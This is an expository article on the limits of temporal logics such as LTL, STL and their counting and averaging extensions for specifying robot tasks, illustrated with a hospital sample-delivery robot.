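# The limits of temporal logic for stating and learning what people want from a task

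## Temporal logic and the example task

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system must behave over time, such as that some condition never arises, that one event always follows another, or that a goal is reached before a deadline. The best known, linear temporal logic (LTL), goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli and was first used to specify computer programs that run concurrently. Roboticists later adopted it for specifying tasks. A person writes what they want the robot to do as a formula, and every complete run of the robot either satisfies or violates it. Whether the formula matches what the person wants depends on which operators the logic has, which basic statements the formula may mention and, where a program learns the formula from examples, which formulas the program can return.

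People accept the notation because each formula has one exact meaning, while an English instruction can be ambiguous. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must localise itself, or work out where it is. This could mean that the robot finds its position once and never loses it again, or that it sometimes loses its position but always recovers it. LTL has a different formula for each meaning.

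Because an LTL formula is exact, software can also use it to plan. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes the standard method for a robot whose moves form a finite map with predictable outcomes. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads an execution step by step and accepts or rejects it. The program then combines the automaton with the map and searches the resulting graph for a path that leads into a loop through an accepting state. Such a path is a plan that satisfies the formula, and if the graph has none, no plan on that map satisfies it. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, but in practice it is usually much smaller than that.

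Joining two formulas with "and" gives another formula, so a hospital can add a rule without rewriting the old ones, and a program can check whether the rules contradict each other. For executions that end, De Giacomo and Vardi classify this check as PSPACE-complete in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. It needs only moderate memory, but the known algorithms can take time exponential in the length of the formula. The problem drops to NP-complete if the length of the execution is capped, according to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026).

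### The hospital robot

In the example task, a robot carries blood samples to the laboratory. The staff want each sample to arrive within ten minutes, the sooner the better. The robot must keep at least 0.25 m from people, and more where that adds little time. It may make at most three trips per battery charge. At night it must stay out of the quiet corridor unless an alarm sounds. It may touch someone in at most one delivery in a thousand.

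A human porter would understand all of this the first time they heard it. Temporal logic can express some parts almost word for word and others not at all.

### Runs, propositions and LTL

A run is one complete execution of the robot, written as a sequence of states. Papers also call it a trace, a trajectory, a word or a signal. A proposition is a statement that is true or false in each state, such as "the robot is in the quiet corridor" or "an alarm is sounding". In LTL, a state is just the list of propositions true in it. A robot that leaves a ward at night, crosses the hall and enters the laboratory might produce the run {ward, night}, {hall, night}, {lab, night}. This run does not include the robot's speed, because no proposition describes it.

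Real motion is continuous, so someone has to decide where one state stops and the next begins. Tumova and colleagues list three conventions: start a new state whenever a proposition changes its truth value, whenever the robot enters a new grid cell, or at fixed time intervals. The choice can determine whether a robot obeys a rule. For example, if the hall must come right after the ward, a robot that waits five seconds in the ward and then enters the hall obeys the rule if a new state starts only when a proposition changes, but breaks it if a new state starts every second, because the state after the first "ward" is "ward" again.

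LTL builds formulas from propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then), plus two temporal operators:

- X φ, "next", is true in a state if φ is true in the following state.
- φ U ψ, "until", is true in a state if ψ is true there or in some later state, and φ is true in every state before that one.

The two most common abbreviations are F φ ("eventually"), which stands for *true* U φ, and G φ ("always"), which stands for ¬F¬φ. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true in the run's first state.

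LTL formulas are evaluated over infinite runs, so consider a run that goes through {ward}, {hall} and {lab}, then stays in {charger} forever. This run satisfies ¬corridor U lab because "lab" is true in the third state and "corridor" is false in the two states before it. The formula doesn't restrict the robot after the third state, so the robot could return through the corridor and still satisfy it. If the staff also wanted the robot to avoid the corridor on the way back, the formula omits part of what they wanted.

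Nesting the operators gives the patterns that roboticists use most. G(request → F response) means that every request eventually gets a response. G F charger is true if the robot keeps returning to the charger forever, and F G charger is true if from some point on it never leaves. Replacing "charger" with "the robot's position is certain" gives the two readings of "localise itself".

### Runs that end

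A delivery ends, so it suits LTLf (the f is for "finite"), which has the same syntax as LTL but is interpreted over runs with a last state. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a system that turns English requirements into formulas, uses LTLf for robot missions for this reason. "Always" means up to and including the last state, and "eventually" means no later than the last state. X φ is true only if a next state exists and φ is true in it, so in the last state X φ is false for every φ. A variant called weak next is true there.

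Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, have a small example that fits the blood samples well. The user of a service robot wants a delivery after every pickup, with no second pickup in between:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

The run {pickup}, {deliver} satisfies the formula. In the first state "pickup" is true, so the part after the arrow has to hold. It does, because a next state exists and "deliver" is true there, so the "until" holds immediately. In the second state "pickup" is false, so the implication holds trivially. The one-state run {pickup, deliver} violates the formula because X requires a next state, and {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} violates it because of the second pickup. The similar-looking formula G(pickup → F X deliver) is also satisfied by the first run and violated by the second, but the third run satisfies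 it, so anyone who tested only the first two runs would not notice the difference.

The same formula can also mean something different when runs are finite. De Giacomo and Vardi show that G F φ and F G φ, which have different meanings in LTL, are equivalent in LTLf. Both mean that φ is true in the last state, because "eventually φ" can only refer to that state once the run has reached it. Somebody who copies a patrol formula from an LTL textbook into a system with finite missions therefore gets a formula about where the robot stops.

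### Distances and deadlines

Unlike those two logics, signal temporal logic (STL) can express measured quantities and lengths of time. Its basic statements compare a real-valued signal with a threshold, such as d ≥ 0.25, where d is the distance in metres to the nearest person. Its temporal operators have time windows. F≤10 φ means that φ is true at some moment within the next ten time units, and G≤10 φ means that φ stays true throughout them. More generally, φ U ψ with a window from a to b is true at time t if ψ is true at some moment between t + a and t + b, and φ is true from t until that moment. STL has no "next" operator because in continuous time no moment has an immediate successor.

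*ReasonSTL* (2026), a system for translating English into STL, applies the same definition to signals sampled at whole time steps, and that version is easy to work through by hand. Suppose the robot approaches the laboratory's hatch, with one sample per second:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d, distance to nearest person (m) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| h, distance to hatch (m) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

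The formula is (d ≥ 0.25) U≤3 (h ≤ 0.5). The robot is at least 0.25 m from everyone at seconds 0, 1 and 2, and within 0.5 m of the hatch at second 3. The run satisfies the formula even though the robot is only 0.2 m from someone when it arrives, because "until" requires the robot to keep its distance only before arrival. The same run does not satisfy F≤3 (h ≤ 0.5) ∧ G≤3 (d ≥ 0.25), which states the two demands separately. Neither formula constrains the robot between samples.

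The recording also has to span the formula's whole time horizon, since six minutes of data can't establish that the robot kept its distance for ten. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each run is long enough. Besides the yes or no, STL assigns each run a number, called its robustness, that gives the margin by which the formula holds or fails.

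STL's numerical measurements and time windows make planning and checking harder. Tumova and colleagues point out that both problems are mostly decidable for LTL but undecidable in general for STL, meaning that no algorithm settles every case. Planners for STL tend to rely on numerical optimisation instead of graph search. Metric temporal logic is a compromise that keeps the time windows but returns to true-or-false propositions, and it allows graph search again.

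### When a formula expresses a requirement

Sakçak and colleagues define a task as the set of runs that count as success, before anyone writes a formula. A requirement is *expressible* in a logic if some formula of the logic accepts exactly the runs the requirement accepts. A formula fails this test if it accepts even one bad run or rejects even one good one. Only runs the robot could produce matter, so two formulas that differ only on impossible runs specify the same task.

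People who complain that a requirement "doesn't fit" temporal logic may mean different things. Sometimes no formula can express the requirement. Suppose the robot must disinfect its tray at every second stop, beginning with the first, and may also do so at the other stops. With one state per stop, numbered from 0, and p for "disinfects the tray", p must be true in every even-numbered state. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that no LTL formula expresses this. The obvious candidate, p ∧ G(p → X¬p) ∧ G(¬p → Xp), is too strict because it makes p alternate between true and false, which rules out a robot that disinfects at every stop, even though the requirement allows it.

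Wolper considers runs where p is true in the first i states, false once, and true from then on. He shows, by induction on how a formula is built, that a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such runs with i greater than n. But p is false only in state i, so a run violates the requirement if i is even and satisfies it if i is odd. A formula with n "next" operators therefore cannot express the requirement, because it has the same truth value on the runs with i = n + 1 and i = n + 2, and only one of those runs satisfies the requirement.

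LTLf has the same limitation. De Giacomo and Vardi give "the run has an even number of states" as a property that LTLf cannot express but a short regular expression can. They propose LDLf, a more expressive logic that allows regular expressions inside the temporal operators and keeps the PSPACE complexity.

In other cases a formula exists but is too long to be practical. Suppose a building has ten fire doors and a warning lamp, and whenever the doors are in the same positions as at the start of the run, the lamp must also be in its starting state. LTL has only forward-looking operators, so the natural formula lists all 1,024 combinations of open and closed doors and specifies the lamp's state separately for each. With twenty doors there would be more than a million combinations. An exercise in MPRI's *Introduction to Verification* (2011), a course in a Paris master's programme, uses a requirement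 of this shape to show that any forward-looking formula must grow exponentially with the number of doors, while a formula with operators for the past grows only in proportion to it.

In *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*, Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023) proved that LTLf and its past-only counterpart express the same properties, but that each can be exponentially shorter than the other, depending on the property. For some everyday wishes, the past version is closer to how people speak. For example, Artale, Geatti and Gigante (2025) write "reach a goal while always obeying a safety rule" as goal ∧ H rule, where H means "at every moment so far".

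And some requirements become easy once somebody adds a proposition. Let q be true in the first state and flip at every step. The disinfection rule is then

q ∧ G(q → X¬q) ∧ G(¬q → Xq) ∧ G(q → p)

Wolper's version puts "there is some q such that" in front of the formula, and he warns that a logic with such quantifiers is drastically harder to reason in. A robot can avoid the quantifier by storing q as a bit in memory. Part of the rule is then in the software that flips the bit, and a program that learns LTL formulas from runs recorded without q can't find a correct formula because none exists.

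Even for very simple tasks, the available propositions can determine whether a temporal logic formula can express the task. Sakçak and colleagues describe a robot with no sensors that starts in an unknown cell of a ten-cell corridor and must visit the leftmost cell. If the propositions describe the robot's true position, a formula with a single "eventually" expresses the task, but if they describe only its actions and observations, no formula can. A robot that always moves right has visited the leftmost cell if it started there but not if it started one cell over, and its actions are identical in both cases. Similarly, a rule about touching people in the hospital needs a proposition for contact and a sensor that can detect it.

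### The hospital task in formulas

The formulas below express the staff's request in the plain logics, with time in minutes. When a formula needs both a time window and a yes-or-no proposition, STL can treat the proposition as a signal with the values 0 and 1.

| Part of the request | Formula | What resists |
|---|---|---|
| Sample at the laboratory within ten minutes | G(pickup → F≤10 deliver) | "The sooner the better" |
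| At least 0.25 m from people | G(d ≥ 0.25) | "More where that costs little time" |
| At most three trips per charge | ¬F(start ∧ X(¬charge U (start ∧ X(¬charge U (start ∧ X(¬charge U start)))))) | Nothing, but the formula grows with the limit |
| Out of the quiet corridor at night unless an alarm sounds | G((night ∧ ¬alarm) → ¬corridor) | Exceptions that nobody listed |
| A touch in at most one delivery in a thousand | None for a single delivery | The whole rule |

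A formula can express the deadline, but it can't rank the deliveries that meet it, which the staff also want. It only separates runs that satisfy it from runs that don't, so a two-minute delivery and a nine-minute delivery count the same. Tightening the window to F≤5 doesn't help, because that rejects a six-minute delivery that the staff would gladly accept.

Extra distance "where that costs little time" is a harder case, because the added time depends on routes the robot did not take. De Giacomo and Vardi remark, in a discussion of planning, that linear-time logics concern the runs that actually happen, not the ones that were possible. A recording of the robot squeezing past a visitor at 0.3 m doesn't show whether a wider route would have added two seconds or two minutes.

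The battery rule is ugly, but it exactly rules out a trip start followed by three more with no charging in between. Each additional permitted trip adds another layer to the formula. The rule relies on "start" being true in only one state per trip; if it stays true for three consecutive samples, one trip counts as three. The robot's software could instead keep a counter and supply a proposition "over the limit", which would reduce the formula to G ¬over and move the counting out of the logic.

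The corridor formula matches what the staff said, but it gives the wrong result in a case they probably never thought of. A robot that enters the corridor during an alarm violates the formula as soon as the alarm stops, before it has had a chance to leave. Adding a grace period can fix this case, but the formula may still fail in others that nobody has anticipated.

The contact rule limits how often touches occur across many deliveries, but a formula about one delivery can only express whether a touch occurred. Forbidding every touch, with G ¬touch, would be far stricter than what the staff said. It would also be redundant, because a robot that always keeps 0.25 m away never touches anyone. For the same reason, the allowance of one touch in a thousand has no effect if the distance rule is read literally. The staff presumably know that visitors step backwards without looking and never meant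 the 0.25 m as absolute, but G(d ≥ 0.25) allows no exceptions.

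## Testing whether a requirement can be judged from one run

Before looking for a formula, it helps to imagine a judge who sees a record of one complete run, containing only the chosen propositions, and must decide whether the run meets the requirement. If the judge sometimes lacks the information to decide, no LTL or LTLf formula over those propositions expresses the requirement, because the truth of such a formula depends only on that record. The same test works for STL, except that the record contains signals instead of propositions.

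Sakçak and colleagues give an exact version of this test. Let T be the set of successful runs, described in full with every position, action and sensor reading, and let c be the operation that reduces a run to what the propositions record. Then c(T) is the set of records of successful runs, and c⁻¹(c(T)) is the set of all runs that have one of those records. The requirement passes if c⁻¹(c(T)) = T, which means that no unsuccessful run has the same record as a successful one.

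In the hospital example, the ten-minute deadline passes the test because a single run either meets it or misses it. "The sooner the better" fails because it has no yes-or-no answer, and the allowance of one touch in a thousand deliveries fails because it concerns a probability over many runs. Requirements can also fail in less obvious ways.

### Runs that did not happen

Suppose the staff add that the robot must always be able to get back to its charger. The robot then spends an entire run in the hall. In one building the door to the charger is open, but the robot never goes through it. In another the door is locked. The two records are identical, but the requirement holds only in the first building, so the judge would need to see the floor plan.

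Checking a formula against every run the building allows, as verification software does, doesn't help either. Gordon proves this in Cambridge lecture slides. The locked building allows only one run, staying in the hall forever, and the open building allows that run too. Any LTL formula that is true of every run in the open building is therefore also true of the locked building's only run, so no LTL formula can show that the open building meets the requirement and the locked one doesn't.

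The nearest LTL formula, G F charger, requires the robot to actually return to the charger again and again, which is more than staff are asking for if they only want it never to strand itself.

Branching-time logics can express the requirement that a robot always be able to reach its charger. In computation tree logic (CTL), A means "on every run from here" and E means "on some run from here", so the requirement is written AG(EF charger), which means that from every state the robot could get into, some continuation leads to the charger. Such a formula is true or false of a state in a map of possible moves. A program that learns from recordings has only the runs that happened, so someone has to supply that map.

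Gordon points out that CTL cannot express some LTL formulas, including F G φ, one of the two readings of "localise itself". In *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, Emerson and Halpern (1986) define CTL*, which covers both LTL and CTL by allowing A or E in front of any LTL formula. They consider linear time generally adequate for verifying existing concurrent programs, where people usually want a property to hold on every run, but recommend branching time for specifications that must guarantee alternatives exist. This suggests using LTL for rules about what a robot does and a branching logic for rules about which options it keeps open.

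### Requirements that compare runs

"Treat two similar patients alike" fails the test for another reason. Suppose each delivery is one run, and two patients have equally urgent samples. One sample takes three minutes to deliver and the other nine. Both meet the deadline, so a judge would have to see both deliveries to notice the unequal treatment.

No formula about a single delivery can require the robot to treat patients alike. A robot that always takes three minutes treats them alike, and so does one that always takes nine, so the formula has to accept both three-minute and nine-minute runs. It then also accepts both deliveries of the robot that favours one patient, taking three minutes for that patient and nine for the other. Equal treatment is a requirement on a set of runs, which computer scientists call a hyperproperty.

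Sometimes a longer run solves the problem. If one run covers a whole day, both deliveries are in the same record. Let "fast" or "slow" be true at the moment of each delivery, along with "urgent" where it applies. The formula

¬(F(urgent ∧ fast) ∧ F(urgent ∧ slow))

then forbids treating some urgent samples quickly and others slowly on the same day. It doesn't compare a patient on Monday with a patient on Tuesday, so the decision about where a run begins and ends is part of the specification.

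### Facts the propositions leave out

Even when a requirement concerns a single run, LTL cannot express it if the propositions omit the fact it depends on. Sakçak and colleagues describe a robot that has to localise itself while moving imprecisely around an environment with landmarks on its boundary. They draw two paths. On both, the robot never loses track of its position for good, so both satisfy G F localised ("always eventually"). Only one satisfies F G localised ("eventually always"), because on the other the robot keeps losing track of its position. LTL can distinguish the paths only if the record includes the proposition "localised", which describes what the robot knows. A record of where the robot really was may not settle whether that proposition is true.

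In another of their examples, a robot starts in one of two opposite corners of a symmetrical building and has to find out which. In a lit cell its sensor reports either "light" or "indeterminate", and in a dark cell either "dark" or "indeterminate". One clear reading settles which corner it started in. F(light ∨ dark) expresses the task if the propositions describe sensor readings. No formula expresses it if they describe the robot's true positions, because the same path could produce a clear reading on one run and only indeterminate readings on another.

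The sensorless robot in the ten-cell corridor was the reverse case. The requirement could be judged from the robot's true positions but not from its actions and observations, so neither kind of record is better for every task.

Sakçak and colleagues also consider a record that lists, at each step, every position the robot can't yet rule out. The robot is then "localised" when one position is left. Any task with an LTL formula over this record also has one over actions and observations, since those determine the list. The converse is false. For example, if a distance sensor sometimes returns a number with the wrong sign, the task "receive at least one negative reading" has a formula over actions and observations but not over the list, which doesn't preserve the readings.

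One result is useful to anyone who has to replace ideal propositions with ones that a robot can detect. Suppose a system has finitely many states, actions and observations, and a task on it has an LTL formula over true positions. If the task also passes the judge's test for actions and observations, then it has an LTL formula over them too, though the new formula may look quite different.

### Requirements that pass and still have no formula

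A requirement can pass the test and still have no LTL formula. For example, a judge can check the rule about disinfecting the tray at every second stop by looking at stops 0, 2, 4 and so on in the record, but no LTL formula expresses it. Wolper proved this using runs in which p (here, "the tray is disinfected") holds at every stop except one. A formula with n "next" operators gives the same result for all such runs in which more than n stops come before the exception.

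His induction works because each operator has only a limited effect. X φ ("next") is true if φ is true one state later, where the remaining run has the same shape but one fewer p before the gap, so n "next" operators use up at most n p's. An "until" depends on whether its two parts are true in successive states. By the induction hypothesis, each part has the same truth value wherever more than n p's remain before the gap, so an extra p at the front only repeats a check with the same outcome. The same proof covers every third stop, every fourth, and so on.

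De Giacomo and Vardi recall the classical result that LTLf expresses exactly the star-free regular languages, and LTL has the corresponding limit over infinite runs. Regular expressions describe sequences by joining pieces, allowing alternatives, and repeating a piece any number of times with a star. Star-free expressions cannot use the star but can use complements, meaning "every sequence except these". "Always p" is star-free because it excludes exactly the sequences that contain a state without p. LTLf therefore cannot express "any sequence of even length", written (true; true)*, because no star-free expression describes it.

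*Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (Newman and Plummer, 2026) uses an equivalent condition that is easier to apply by hand. A requirement meets it if, for some number n, once a block of states has occurred n times in a row, further repetitions never change the verdict. For infinite runs, this must also hold for blocks inside a part that repeats forever. The battery rule meets the condition because four trips without charging break it and a fifth makes no difference. The disinfection rule doesn't, because inserting one more stop before a missed disinfection can change the verdict however many stops came before. LTL can therefore count up to a fixed limit but can't tell whether a count of any size is odd or even. Some counting requirements, such as "as many deliveries as pickups", can't be expressed by regular expressions either.

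*On the Expressive Power of Temporal Logic* (Cohen, Perrin and Pin, 1993) shows that, for finite runs, an algorithm can determine which side of the boundary a regular requirement falls on by checking an algebraic property.

### Adding a clock or regular expressions

The proposition q, which flips at every step, repairs the disinfection rule by acting as a clock. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) adds such clocks to a version of LTLf whose operators refer to earlier steps. The clocks are basic statements of the form "this position leaves remainder r when divided by m", and they let the logic express languages that are not star-free. But a clock counts positions. If the staff want the tray disinfected at every second *delivery*, and deliveries come at irregular stops, the robot can't work out from the stop's number whether to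 disinfect the tray.

LDLf, the logic that De Giacomo and Vardi propose, handles both rules. It has two constructions built around a regular expression ρ:

- ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if some stretch of the run, starting now, matches ρ and leads to a state where φ is true.
- [ρ]φ is true if every stretch that starts now and matches ρ leads to a state where φ is true.

Since "true" matches any single step, [(true; true)*] p requires p after 0, 2, 4 and every other even number of steps, which is the rule about stops. With d for "delivers", the rule about deliveries, beginning with the first, is

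[((¬d)*; d; (¬d)*; d)*; (¬d)*](d → p)

The expression in square brackets matches any stretch with an even number of deliveries. If the robot makes a delivery in the state that follows such a stretch, it must disinfect the tray in that state.

LDLf can express every regular requirement on finite runs. Its main drawback is that its formulas are hard to read, as the one above shows. In *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, Smith and Vardi (2021) also found that the original method for turning formulas into automata recurses forever if a star applies to an expression that can match a stretch of length zero. They fix this by replacing the regular expressions with automata, and the resulting logic can also refer to the past.

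On finite runs, G F localised and F G localised both mean only that the robot is localised in the last state, and regular expressions don't restore the distinction between them. Someone who wants the robot to find its position and never lose it again during a finite mission can write F localised ∧ G(localised → G localised). This formula rejects a run in which the robot finds its position, loses it and recovers it just before the end.

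Most formulas don't need this kind of rewriting. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) reports that typical patterns from process modelling and planning very often keep their meaning when runs are finite rather than infinite.

### How much the star-free limit matters

The star-free limit rules out none of the five parts of the hospital request, but several fail the judge's test. A theorem by Newman and Plummer suggests more generally that the star-free limit matters little for many tasks. They treat a mission as a game on a finite map, where the robot chooses some moves and its surroundings, such as visitors and doors, choose the others. A plan is *positional* if the robot's next move depends only on the current state of the game, not on how the game got there. A requirement is positional if, on every such map, a single positional plan guarantees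 success from every starting state from which the robot can guarantee it. They prove that LTL can express every positional requirement that is ω-regular, meaning that a finite automaton can check it over infinite runs.

The proof considers, for each partial run, the set of continuations that would make it a success. If the requirement is positional and two partial runs end with the same propositions true, one run's set must contain the other's. Otherwise, on some map, the robot could reach the same place by either run and need a different next move depending on which it took. When a block of states is repeated, the set can therefore only grow or only shrink. An ω-regular requirement has only finitely many such sets, so the set eventually stops changing. Further repetitions then make no difference, which is the condition for star-free requirements. A separate argument covers blocks inside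 a part of the run that recurs forever.

The disinfection rule shows what the theorem excludes. Suppose visitors can delay the robot so it reaches a junction after either an odd or an even number of stops. Two loops start there, one with disinfectant at its first, third and fifth stops, the other at its second, fourth and sixth. To choose the right loop, the robot has to remember whether the number of stops before the junction was odd or even.

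Many ordinary errands need memory too, though. "Visit the laboratory and visit the pharmacy", or F lab ∧ F pharmacy, is not positional, because at a junction between the two the robot has to remember where it has already been. LTL can express this errand, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can. Each half is positional by itself, so joining two positional rules with "and" can produce a specification that the theorem doesn't cover.

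The theorem also leaves open a case that matters for simple robots, in which nothing opposes the robot and it may use a different positional plan for each starting state. Newman and Plummer do not know whether every ω-regular requirement that is positional in this weaker sense has an LTL formula.

Experience with hardware suggests that the limit matters in some fields. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that the industrial specification languages PSL and Intel's ForSpec extend LTL with forms of regular expression.

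## Stating counts, sums, averages and durations

The battery rule, at most three trips per charge, has an LTL formula because three is a fixed number. That formula nests one "until" for each permitted trip, and rewriting it would hardly reduce the nesting. *Counting LTL* (Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet, 2010) cites a proof that any LTL formula for "somewhere in the run, a occurs at least k times with no b in between" needs at least k − 1 nested "until" operators. Breaking the battery rule takes four trips without a charge, so k is 4 and the formula needs at least three nested operators, while a limit of fifty trips would need at least fifty.

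Their own logic, CLTL, attaches a count to the "until" operator. The formula φ U[C] ψ means φ U ψ with the extra demand that the states before ψ meet the counting condition C. The battery rule becomes

¬F(¬charge U[#start = 4] *true*)

where #start is the number of states in the stretch in which "start" is true. This agrees with the LTL formula as long as the robot never starts a trip in a charging state, and changing the limit now means changing one number. CLTL can also add counts with positive weights. If a trip to the far wing drains the battery twice as much as a trip nearby, the staff can limit #near + 2·#far.

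Every CLTL formula can be translated into LTL, so CLTL adds no expressive power, but its formulas are shorter. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that satisfiability (does any run satisfy the formula?) and model checking (does every run of a given system satisfy it?) can require memory exponential in the length of the CLTL formula, whereas LTL needs only polynomial memory. If the conditions can also include subtracting one count from another, both problems become undecidable.

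### Counts with no fixed limit

LTLf can't express "as many deliveries as pickups", which needs that subtraction. Suppose each state of a run is either a pickup or a delivery, and some formula accepts exactly the balanced runs. The formula translates into an automaton with N states. There are N + 1 possible openings with between 0 and N pickups, so two of them, with different numbers of pickups i and j, must leave the automaton in the same state. If i deliveries follow each opening, the automaton accepts both runs or rejects both, but only the run with i pickups is balanced. The same argument rules out LDLf, since its formulas also translate into finite automata.

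The argument fails if the difference between pickups and deliveries has a stated bound. If a robot's tray holds one sample, a run is balanced exactly when pickups and deliveries alternate, starting with a pickup and ending with a delivery. If the tray holds three, a formula still exists, but it has to distinguish four possible loads. Repeating a block of states either leaves the load unchanged or eventually takes it above the tray's capacity or below zero. After enough repetitions, further ones make no difference, so the requirement is still star-free.

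Proportions are also comparisons of counts. "At least 95% of deliveries on time" means at least 19 on-time deliveries for every late one, and no LTLf formula can express that for runs of every length.

One solution is to add arithmetic to the logic. Alsmann and colleagues study a version of LTLf with past operators and linear inequalities over counts, in which #pickup − #deliver = 0 holds for runs with equal numbers of pickups and deliveries. They use it to analyse a type of neural network called a state space model, and find that a network computing with a fixed number of bits can't recognise such properties. The number of bits has to grow with the logarithm of the run's length. A counter in a robot's software is limited in the same way, since eight bits can count only to 255.

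### Adding "most of the time"

Even a very weak form of counting can make a logic impossible to check automatically. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn (2020), in *"Most of" leads to undecidability*, add one operator to a small fragment of LTLf that has "eventually" and "always" but neither "next" nor "until". The operator, PM φ ("majority in the past"), is true in a state if φ was true in at least half of the earlier states. Adding it makes both satisfiability and model checking (here, deciding whether some run of a given system satisfies the formula) undecidable.

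The proof uses PM to encode a computer in formulas. The formula PM φ ∧ PM ¬φ, abbreviated Half φ, means that φ was true in exactly half of the earlier states. Half φ can be true only in even-numbered states, counting from 0, because an odd number of earlier states has no exact half.

The next step forces two markers, "white" and "shadow", to alternate. Every state has exactly one marker, the first is white, and G(white ↔ Half white) holds. If states are numbered from 0, the odd-numbered ones must be shadows because exactly half of an odd number of earlier states cannot be white. Each later even-numbered state is white because exactly half of the states before it are white. Further formulas of this kind make each shadow copy the propositions of the white state just before it, which recovers part of what the "next" operator does.

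Now the logic can compare two counts. Let a and b be propositions that occur only in white states, and let b′ be the shadow's copy of b. In a white state, the formula

Half((white ∧ a) ∨ (shadow ∧ ¬b′))

is true exactly when a and b have occurred equally often. If there are m earlier shadows, there are also m earlier white states, and half of the earlier states is m. The shadows without b′ number m minus the occurrences of b. Adding the occurrences of a gives m only if the two counts are equal.

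That is enough to describe a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters that it can raise by one, lower by one and test for zero. The white states list the machine's steps, and a counter is at zero when it has been raised as many times as it has been lowered. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn write a formula that some run satisfies exactly when the machine reaches a chosen state. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Minsky machine reaches a chosen state, so none can decide satisfiability for the logic. Model checking is also undecidable, because a system may allow every possible run, and checking such a system would settle satisfiability.

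Their paper also offers a usable compromise called LTL%. It keeps all of LTLf and allows percentages, but only in the form "eventually ψ, and at that point φ has been true in at least (or at most) k% of the earlier states". Percentages can't be nested or negated. With "end" marking the last state, a hospital could write

F(end ∧ P≥50% available)

to require that the robot be available for at least half of its shift. Satisfiability and model checking are both decidable. The restriction on negation does little harm here, because a shift breaks the rule exactly when F(end ∧ P<50% available) is true, and a program can search for such a shift. What LTL% can't express is a percentage that must hold at every moment. The percentages are also shares of states, so a rule about the share of punctual deliveries needs a record with one state per delivery.

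Replacing the formula with a trained network causes similar problems. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can recognise majorities and much more complicated relations between counts. It also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer with just two attention layers, whether it accepts at least one input.

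### Sums and long-run averages

Other logics measure averages instead of testing for a majority. In *Averaging in LTL* (2014), Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel give each formula a value based on averages over a run's future, so that a condition can be partly fulfilled. They prove that computing this value is undecidable, even approximately. In *Discounting in LTL* (2014), Almagor, Boker and Kupferman give less weight to later events. They show that model checking stays decidable with discounting, but that some problems become undecidable once an averaging operator is added.

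Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values*, work out which logics can take on sums. Their basic statements are Sum(v) ≥ c and Avg(v) ≥ c, where the sum or average of a variable v runs from the beginning up to the current state. Adding either to LTL makes model checking undecidable. It stays decidable for a branching-time logic restricted to "next", "some run eventually" (EF) and "every run always" (AG). One of their examples is

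AG(Avg(correct) ≥ 0.95 ∧ Sum(energy) ≥ 0)

which requires that at least 95% of a system's outputs so far be correct and that its energy never fall below zero.

The first half of that formula allows no errors in the first 19 outputs. For example, an error in the tenth output brings the average down to 0.9 and violates the rule, however well the system does afterwards. Someone who wants to judge reliability only after a hundred outputs can add a variable "one" that always equals 1 and write AG(Sum(one) ≥ 100 → Avg(correct) ≥ 0.95).

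The decision procedure describes a run by how many times it uses each connection on the system's map, so a sum is a linear expression in those counts. The total can reach 3 if there are whole-number counts that bring it to 3 and the connections form a path. An algorithm for the arithmetic of addition can check this, but it takes triply exponential time in the worst case, and Boker and colleagues show that a large improvement is unlikely.

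The restricted logic also omits "on every run, eventually", so it cannot directly require the robot to deliver at some point, but a formula can set a deadline instead. With one state per second, AG(Sum(one) ≥ 600 → Sum(deliver) ≥ 1) requires at least one delivery within the first ten minutes of every run.

LTL itself can be extended with averages if they cover an entire infinite run. Boker and colleagues prove that model checking remains decidable with statements such as LimInfAvg(available) ≥ 0.5, which bounds the robot's long-run average availability from below. No finite beginning of a run affects this average, so no finite recording can confirm or refute the formula. For example, a robot that is out of service for its first year can still satisfy it.

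*The logic of temporal domination* (Studer, 2023) offers a related way to require balance. The formula A ≪ B means that B's count gets ahead of A's by more than any given number. If neither proposition dominates the other, the difference between their counts stays within some bound forever, which Studer reads as "A and B hold almost equally often". This condition could require a robot to serve two wards about equally, which LTL can't express. But the condition doesn't fix the bound, so one ward could be a million visits behind, and every finite run would satisfy it. Staff who can name an acceptable difference, such as five visits, can use ordinary LTL. Studer left open whether satisfiability is decidable for the new logic.

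### Durations and totals in STL

STL's time windows handle deadlines, as in F≤10 deliver, and uninterrupted stretches, as in G≤5 quiet. They are much less convenient for limiting the total time across separate stretches. Suppose the robot may block a corridor for at most 60 seconds in any ten minutes. It might block the corridor in a dozen short episodes, none long enough to matter alone.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add an operator that requires a formula to be true for at least a given total time within a window. An upper limit must be written as a lower limit on the opposite condition, so "blocking in at most 60 of any 600 one-second samples" becomes "not blocking in at least 540". One of their examples comes from the electrical standard IEEE 1547-2018, which lets a generator push the voltage above 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most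 1.6 milliseconds in any minute. Another concerns an artificial pancreas, where single episodes of low blood sugar can be harmless but become dangerous if they occur too often.

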